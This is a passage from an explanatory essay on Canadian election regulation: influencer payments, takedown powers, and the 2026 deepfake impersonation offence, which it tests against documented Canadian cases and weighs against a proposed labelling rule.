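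Zwibel also objected to regulating issue advertising. If a party has a policy on child care, a union's advertisement about child care can count as election advertising even if it doesn't name a party. She quoted the US Supreme Court's description of the boundary between issue advocacy and political advocacy as "a line in the sand drawn on a windy day". To enforce the rule, the Chief Electoral Officer would have to know which issues every party and candidate had taken up.

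Seidle supported third-party limits, arguing that limits on parties and candidates are not effective without them. But he thought the proposed limits for the months before the election period, about $1 million nationally, were too high. Those limits do not cover issue advertising, so Parliament had partly avoided the problem Zwibel raised outside the election period.

Zwibel's objection applies mainly to the broader definition that Dubois and Reepschlager later proposed. Under that definition, if the union paid a botnet to spread its message about child care, the cost could also count against its spending limit. The objection hardly applies to advertising registries or algorithm audits, which do not restrict how much anyone can spend. Dubois did not respond to Zwibel at the hearing. In their article, she and Reepschlager do not defend the limits in detail, and they make their case on the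 condition that Canadians "continue to value" them as democratic safeguards.

The two positions are partly compatible. Parliament could raise the limits, or drop issue advertising from the definition, and still count money paid to a botnet. Pal warned against restricting people's ability to share information organically, and a rule about paid distribution would not affect unpaid sharing. But Dubois's later work on influencers shows that relying on payment also has problems.

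### Paid influencers

Dubois returned to the placement-cost test in *Canada's Election Laws Aren't Ready for Social Media Influencers*, a 2023 essay from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. She argued that the registries capture only advertisements bought through a platform's own system, so a campaign can avoid them by paying an influencer directly. Followers trust influencers and feel a social connection to them. Campaigns can use that trust to get around transparency rules and spending limits, or to distance themselves from a message.

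A single rule for influencers is difficult because they do more than advertise, and a rule designed for advertisers could easily burden influencers who act as volunteers or journalists. Dubois and Stahl (2025) described eight roles in *Influencers and Elections*. Five are tied to campaigns: advertiser, celebrity endorser, media outlet, volunteer and data broker. In the other three, influencers act more independently, as journalists, lobbyists or ordinary people who shape political conversations.

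Dubois, Stahl and three other researchers then compared the rules in 18 countries and the European Union in *Influence and Political Integrity*, published in November 2026 with International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. According to the University of Ottawa, they found that election rules usually apply to influencers only when a payment is made. Commercial advertising rules are more developed but usually exclude political content, so an influencer who has extensive obligations when promoting a product may have none when promoting a candidate.

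The team considers payment an increasingly inadequate test for election advertising. Suppose a cooking influencer endorses a party leader. If the party pays the platform to boost her video, the placement cost is obvious. If the party pays her by bank transfer, the platform may never know. The party might instead offer her a free trip on the campaign plane, or she might simply like the leader and receive nothing.

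Canadian rules may already cover the bank transfer in practice. According to IAB Canada, an advertising trade body, Elections Canada requires disclosure of any paid effort to influence voters, even in organic content. The free trip is harder to cover with a test based on money, and the unpaid endorsement is hard to distinguish from ordinary political speech.

The report makes 17 recommendations to election authorities, legislators and platforms. They include clearly defining influencers and regulating both monetary and non-monetary compensation, according to International IDEA's *Regulating Social Media Influencers in Politics*. The free trip would then count as compensation. The team also calls for free-expression safeguards and advises against blanket bans on political content, which are hard to enforce and could restrict legitimate speech.

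These safeguards address part of Zwibel's concern, although the team was not responding to her. A rule that counts gifts as compensation still requires a recognisable exchange between a campaign and an influencer. Regulating people who receive nothing would be much harder to justify, although a volunteer with 200,000 followers may have more influence than a small paid advertisement.

### Orders to remove content

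Chris Tenove, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, has proposed a more direct power over content than Dubois did in 2018. On 26 May 2026 he testified on Bill C-25, which became the Strong and Free Elections Act. In his opening statement, published in the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *House of Commons Testimony*, he pointed out that neither the Chief Electoral Officer nor the Commissioner of Canada Elections could require prompt removal of prohibited impersonation or false claims about electoral processes. Elections BC, the provincial election agency, has that power under British Columbia law. Tenove wanted Parliament to give the Commissioner the same power.

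Under his proposal, the Commissioner could order a platform to take down a post that sends voters to the wrong polling place while people can still vote, but prosecuting the person behind it could take months. A public official would decide what to remove, so a platform would have less reason to delete satire as a precaution than under a law like NetzDG. The Commissioner could still make mistakes, and a wrongly removed post might not return until after the election.

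The power Tenove proposed would not cover the botnet sharing "Vote for me on Monday", because the message is neither false nor an impersonation. Dubois is not known to have commented on his proposal, and it is unclear whether Parliament added the power before the bill received royal assent 23 days later.

Tenove also asked Parliament to make sure that chatbots and other AI services document and report all political advertising spending, now that OpenAI has begun running advertisements on ChatGPT in some markets. That would cover advertisements shown beside a chatbot's answer, but an answer that favours a party without payment would raise the same difficulty as the unpaid influencer. He called for separate transparency mechanisms for inaccurate or manipulated answers.

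## Deepfakes and the 2026 change to the Canada Elections Act

The bots and advertisements that Dubois discussed with MPs in 2018 mostly carried messages that people had written. Her 2024 report *The Political Uses of AI in Canada* also covers synthetic content, which is computer-generated text, images, audio or video meant to imitate real material. Her co-author was Michelle Bartleman, a doctoral student at the University of Ottawa who studies generative AI in journalism. In 2026 Parliament made some deepfakes an offence, and the cases in the report are useful for testing how far that offence reaches.

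### A collection of Canadian cases

Bartleman and Dubois wanted to start a discussion about how AI fits into each phase of an election, and to help policy makers, parties and technology companies look for ways to reduce harm. They left out the use of AI to run government services, which other researchers were already studying. The project grew out of an April 2023 panel where Dubois hosted five scholars, including McKelvey and Bradshaw.

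They looked for Canadian examples and wrote each one up as a short case. They do not claim the list is complete, because many uses of AI take place inside companies or campaign war rooms, and some users hide them. The cases therefore lean towards AI that somebody noticed, often because it had gone wrong. The cases can show that something has happened in Canada, but not how often it happens or whether it changed any votes.

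Anthony Furey, a candidate for mayor of Toronto in June 2023, released a 42-page platform illustrated with AI-generated images. One showed a woman with three arms. Others showed an illegible name tag, a downtown street that nobody could quite identify and a homeless camp that seemed to have more tents than usual. Furey's campaign confirmed that the images were synthetic, but the platform had not disclosed this, and people might never have asked if they hadn't noticed the third arm.

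In January 2023 the Alberta Party, which had no seats in the provincial legislature, posted an Instagram video of a man recommending the party to people who did not want to vote for either main party. The man was a computer-generated avatar, one of about 140 stock avatars offered by Synthesia, whose software makes an avatar read any script. Social media users soon pointed this out, and the post disappeared. The party's leader, Barry Morishita, acknowledged that the video was synthetic and said the party had wanted to be innovative and to start a discussion about policies rather than people.

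Most of the deepfakes of Canadian politicians that Bartleman and Dubois found were jokes. A rough one from 2019 turned Andrew Scheer, then the Conservative leader, into the comic character Pee-wee Herman for a public service announcement about crack cocaine. A much more convincing video from 2022 showed Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, reading a satirical version of a children's book. In 2023 someone used cloned voices to fake an interview of Trudeau by the American podcaster Joe Rogan.

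Bartleman and Dubois thought more malicious uses were easy to imagine, and such uses have since appeared. According to BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* (2026), deepfakes of Mark Carney are widespread on Facebook. Some promote investment schemes, and in one he appears to call for a ban on cars.

### What the panel said about trust and responsibility

The report's chapter on "critical challenges" summarises the panellists' concerns, not Dubois's own proposals. It contains many more questions than answers and does not recommend a rule on labels.

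The part on clarity, for example, is about the word "AI", not about telling voters what is synthetic. Wendy Wong, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, doubted that people in public debates know what they mean by the term. Bartleman and Dubois conclude that each kind of tool needs separate consideration. They also point out that a fake does not have to involve AI. In 2019, someone made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk by slowing down a video and correcting the pitch.

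Suzie Dunn, a law professor at Dalhousie University, said that people believe fake content and that it will change how some of them vote. She thought the larger issue was that it weakens trust in images and videos generally. A ban on deepfakes is better suited to keeping fakes from misleading voters than to restoring that trust, because voters who have learned to doubt every recording may still doubt genuine ones even if the people who make fakes are punished.

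The discussion of responsibility leaves open whether the duty to prevent harm should fall on those who build, pay for, run or use AI systems, or on governments. Bradshaw expected regulators to struggle for several years over what counts as harm. Companies also develop and deploy AI across borders, which makes national laws hard to enforce.

The report also mentions labels in a passage on election advertising. In the fall of 2023, Google and Meta announced that political advertisers would have to flag their use of AI, and Microsoft created a tool for adding watermarks. Bartleman and Dubois expected such policies to keep changing, but did not say whether the law should require advertisers to flag AI use.

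Dubois gives her own view near the end, in a passage that also appears in the University of Ottawa's *New report looks at AI use in Canadian politics*. She argues that because people design, build and train these tools, people can choose "what guardrails to put up" and how to make the systems transparent and equitable. She supports transparency in general there but does not propose labelling synthetic images. The labels she requested in 2018 were for automated accounts.

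### The gap in the old impersonation rule

Parliament added an impersonation offence to the Canada Elections Act in 2014, after the robocall scandal. In the version the Government of Canada lists as in force from June 2019, the offence applied to anyone who, with intent to mislead, "falsely represents themselves to be" an election official, a candidate or someone acting for a party. Getting another person to do this was also an offence.

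That wording fits a caller who pretends to work for Elections Canada, but it does not fit most deepfakes. Someone who posts a fake recording of a party leader is pretending that the recording is real, not that they are the leader.

Elections Canada's *Protecting Against Threats to the Electoral Process* (2024), which Perrault sent to the public inquiry into foreign interference, identified this gap. A second offence, on misleading publications, did not fill it because it covered only material presented as coming from an election official, a party or a candidate. Perrault's example was a fake audio recording from Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a party leader and a journalist seemed to discuss buying votes. Its maker did not need to present it as an official party statement. The leader lost, though Perrault accepted that nobody can tell how much the recording affected the result.

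A bill to amend the Act, Bill C-65, was before Parliament at the time. It would have clarified that both offences applied whatever the medium, but Perrault wrote that these minor adjustments did not deal with deepfakes. The bill died on 6 January 2025, as the Green MP Elizabeth May later reminded the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs, and that year's federal election took place under the old rule.

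### Perrault's two remedies

Perrault recommended a wider ban and a labelling rule. The ban would cover any misrepresentation that involved manipulating a protected person's voice or image "by any means". It would explicitly protect party leaders and people running for nominations or party leaderships. Perrault also wanted it to apply outside election periods and outside Canada, and to keep the existing exemption for parody and satire.

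Under the labelling rule, electoral communications generated or manipulated by AI would need "a clear transparency marker" during regulated periods and party contests. Elections Canada defined these communications to include everything that parties, candidates and registered third parties tell the public, along with messages from anyone else that are meant to influence how people vote. The rule covered text, images, audio and video. It also covered unpaid messages, so it would not have depended on the placement-cost test that Dubois and Reepschlager criticised.

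### The offence Parliament created

Parliament adopted most of the ban, but not the labelling rule, in the Strong and Free Elections Act, which began as Bill C-25. Cathy Hawara, a senior official at the Privy Council Office, told the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs in May 2026 that the bill would extend the existing prohibitions to impersonation through AI and deepfakes.

The enacted text, published by the Government of Canada, keeps the old forms of impersonation and adds new ones. A person now commits an offence if, with intent to mislead, they create:

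- an image that is "likely to be mistaken for an image of" a protected person;
- an imitation of that person's voice that is likely to be mistaken for the real one; or
- an audio recording that falsely represents anything that person said.

Distributing or publishing such material with the same intent is also an offence. The provision protects the Chief Electoral Officer and his staff, election officers, the Commissioner of Canada Elections, party leaders, candidates, and people authorised to act for a party or candidate. It also protects potential and prospective candidates, nomination contestants and party leadership contestants. The offence applies inside and outside Canada, and its wording does not limit it to election periods.

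The new wording does not mention AI, so a skilled mimic could commit the offence, and so could someone who cut up a genuine speech to reverse its meaning. This wording spared Parliament from defining AI, which Wong had found unclear in public debate. It is less certain whether the image rule covers an altered picture of the real person, such as a genuine photograph of a leader pasted into a different crowd. That picture is already an image of the leader, so a court would have to decide whether anyone could "mistake" it for one.

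The prosecution has to prove an intent to mislead, but not an intent to affect an election. A fraudster who uses a deepfake video of Carney to sell cryptocurrency could be guilty even if he has no interest in politics. Someone who shares the video believing it is real would not be guilty.

The offence also does not mention consent, although Perrault had described the problem as manipulating someone's voice or image without it. Bartleman and Dubois note that a candidate could use voice cloning to make "personalized" calls. The candidate would have approved every word, but voters might well mistake the clone for the candidate. The offence would apply only if letting voters think the candidate had phoned them personally counts as misleading them.

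There is no time limit for starting a prosecution. The Act raised the maximum administrative penalties to $25,000 for individuals and $100,000 for organisations, but the Commissioner cannot impose them for impersonation. She can prosecute, negotiate a compliance agreement or, during an election period, ask a court for an injunction, usually with 48 hours' notice. Tenove had requested that she be able to order takedowns herself, but Parliament did not give her that power.

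### The test applied to the cases

Bartleman and Dubois wrote before this offence existed, so applying it to their cases is an analysis of the statute's wording and not Dubois's view. Suppose that each case arose in a federal campaign, and that Trudeau was still a party leader:

| Case | Imitates a protected person? | Impersonation offence? | Marker under Perrault's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furey's platform images | No | No | Yes |
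| Alberta Party spokesman | No | No | Yes |
| Trudeau reading a satirical book | Yes | Probably not | Only if meant to influence votes |
| Carney calling for a ban on cars | Yes | Yes, if meant to mislead | Only if meant to influence votes |
| Fake endorsement by an influencer | No | No | Yes |

The extra tents in Furey's picture could give voters a false impression of their city, and were arguably more misleading than the three-armed woman. But the impersonation offence applies only to impersonating people, so it doesn't cover an inaccurate picture of a place.

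The Alberta Party's spokesman comes slightly closer to being covered, because the protected list includes anyone authorised to act for a party, and a viewer could have taken him for such a person. But the offence concerns an image that people mistake for an image of a protected person, and this man did not look like anyone who held that position. The party made up a supporter, which the Act does not prohibit.

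The fake Carney video is the kind of case Parliament had in mind. Carney leads a party, the video imitates him, and a voter might just about believe that a politician had proposed banning cars. It would be hard to find out who made the video and prove that they meant people to believe it. The Slovak recording would now be covered too, because it falsely represented what a party leader had said, but a fake featuring only the journalist would not be.

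The list omits influencers, as it does journalists, because they hold no position in the election. Suppose a deepfake shows the cooking influencer from the earlier example endorsing a leader she dislikes. It may persuade more people than a clumsy imitation of the leader would, but it is not impersonation under the Act, however realistic it looks.

The result changes if the fake influencer tells her followers to vote on the wrong day, because the Strong and Free Elections Act also created an offence of knowingly making false or misleading statements about who can vote, or where, when and how to vote. The person must intend the statement to affect the results or disrupt the election. The offence applies regardless of who appears to be speaking, so it would also cover a deepfake of a neighbour or of a person who never existed.

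### Memes and satire

Critics of Bill C-25 argued that its ban is written so broadly that it could cover memes and cartoons and let the government police satire, according to Improve the News Foundation's *Canada targets AI deepfakes foreign meddling in elections* (2026), a news summary that sets out opposing views.

Most memes would fall outside the offence even without special protection. Few people would mistake a cartoon of Carney for a photograph of him. A realistic video of him singing a nursery rhyme might fool somebody for a moment, but the prosecution would still have to prove that its maker meant to mislead people. The Commissioner, not a minister, also decides whether to start a case.

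The accused could rely on a defence that the material was "manifestly for the purpose of parody or satire". The old impersonation offence had an almost identically worded defence, so Parliament extended an existing protection to images and recordings. The defence could matter most for audio, because a recording that falsely represents what a leader said does not have to be convincing to fall within the new wording. Even an obviously fake Rogan interview could meet that part of the test.

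The critics have a point about the defence. The accused has to establish it, and "manifestly" suggests that the joke must be obvious, but deadpan satire often depends on fooling people for a while. A joke can also lose its context as it spreads. The Trudeau video's title made the satire plain, but a ten-second excerpt without the title might look like a real reading. The original maker could point to the full version, while someone who posted the excerpt to deceive people would have a much weaker defence. A comedian might reasonably worry about having to explain the joke to an investigator, even with a good chance of winning in court.

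### What only a label would reach

Perrault's marker would have covered Furey's images and the Alberta Party's spokesman, but the ban applies to neither. In both cases the campaign was openly responsible for the material, and voters were missing only the fact that it was synthetic. Banning such material would be heavy-handed. Parties have legitimate reasons to use these tools, and Perrault mentioned that AI can help them produce campaign material in several languages.

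His wording may be too broad, though. It covers anything AI has "manipulated", which could include a translated leaflet, an email tidied up by a chatbot or a portrait with whitened teeth. If nearly every message carried the marker, voters would learn very little from it about which ones to doubt. Bartleman and Dubois also mention research in which credibility indicators on news and social media posts sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

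People who want to deceive voters would leave the marker off, just as they would stay off a bot register. To charge them for leaving it off, an investigator would have to show that AI had made the material. Bartleman and Dubois say detection is increasingly difficult, especially for humans. When someone ran Furey's website through the detection tool GPTZero, the result only suggested that AI had written parts of it.

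A labelling rule could also affect more satire than the ban does, because Perrault attached the parody exemption to the impersonation offence and did not repeat it for the labelling rule. A satirist who made an AI-generated video to turn people against a candidate might therefore have to label it, although the video could stay up.

A narrower rule could require a label only on realistic images, audio and video of people or events that never existed. It would still apply to the extra tents, the invented supporter and the fake influencer, but a party could use AI to translate a leaflet or correct the spelling in an email without labelling it.
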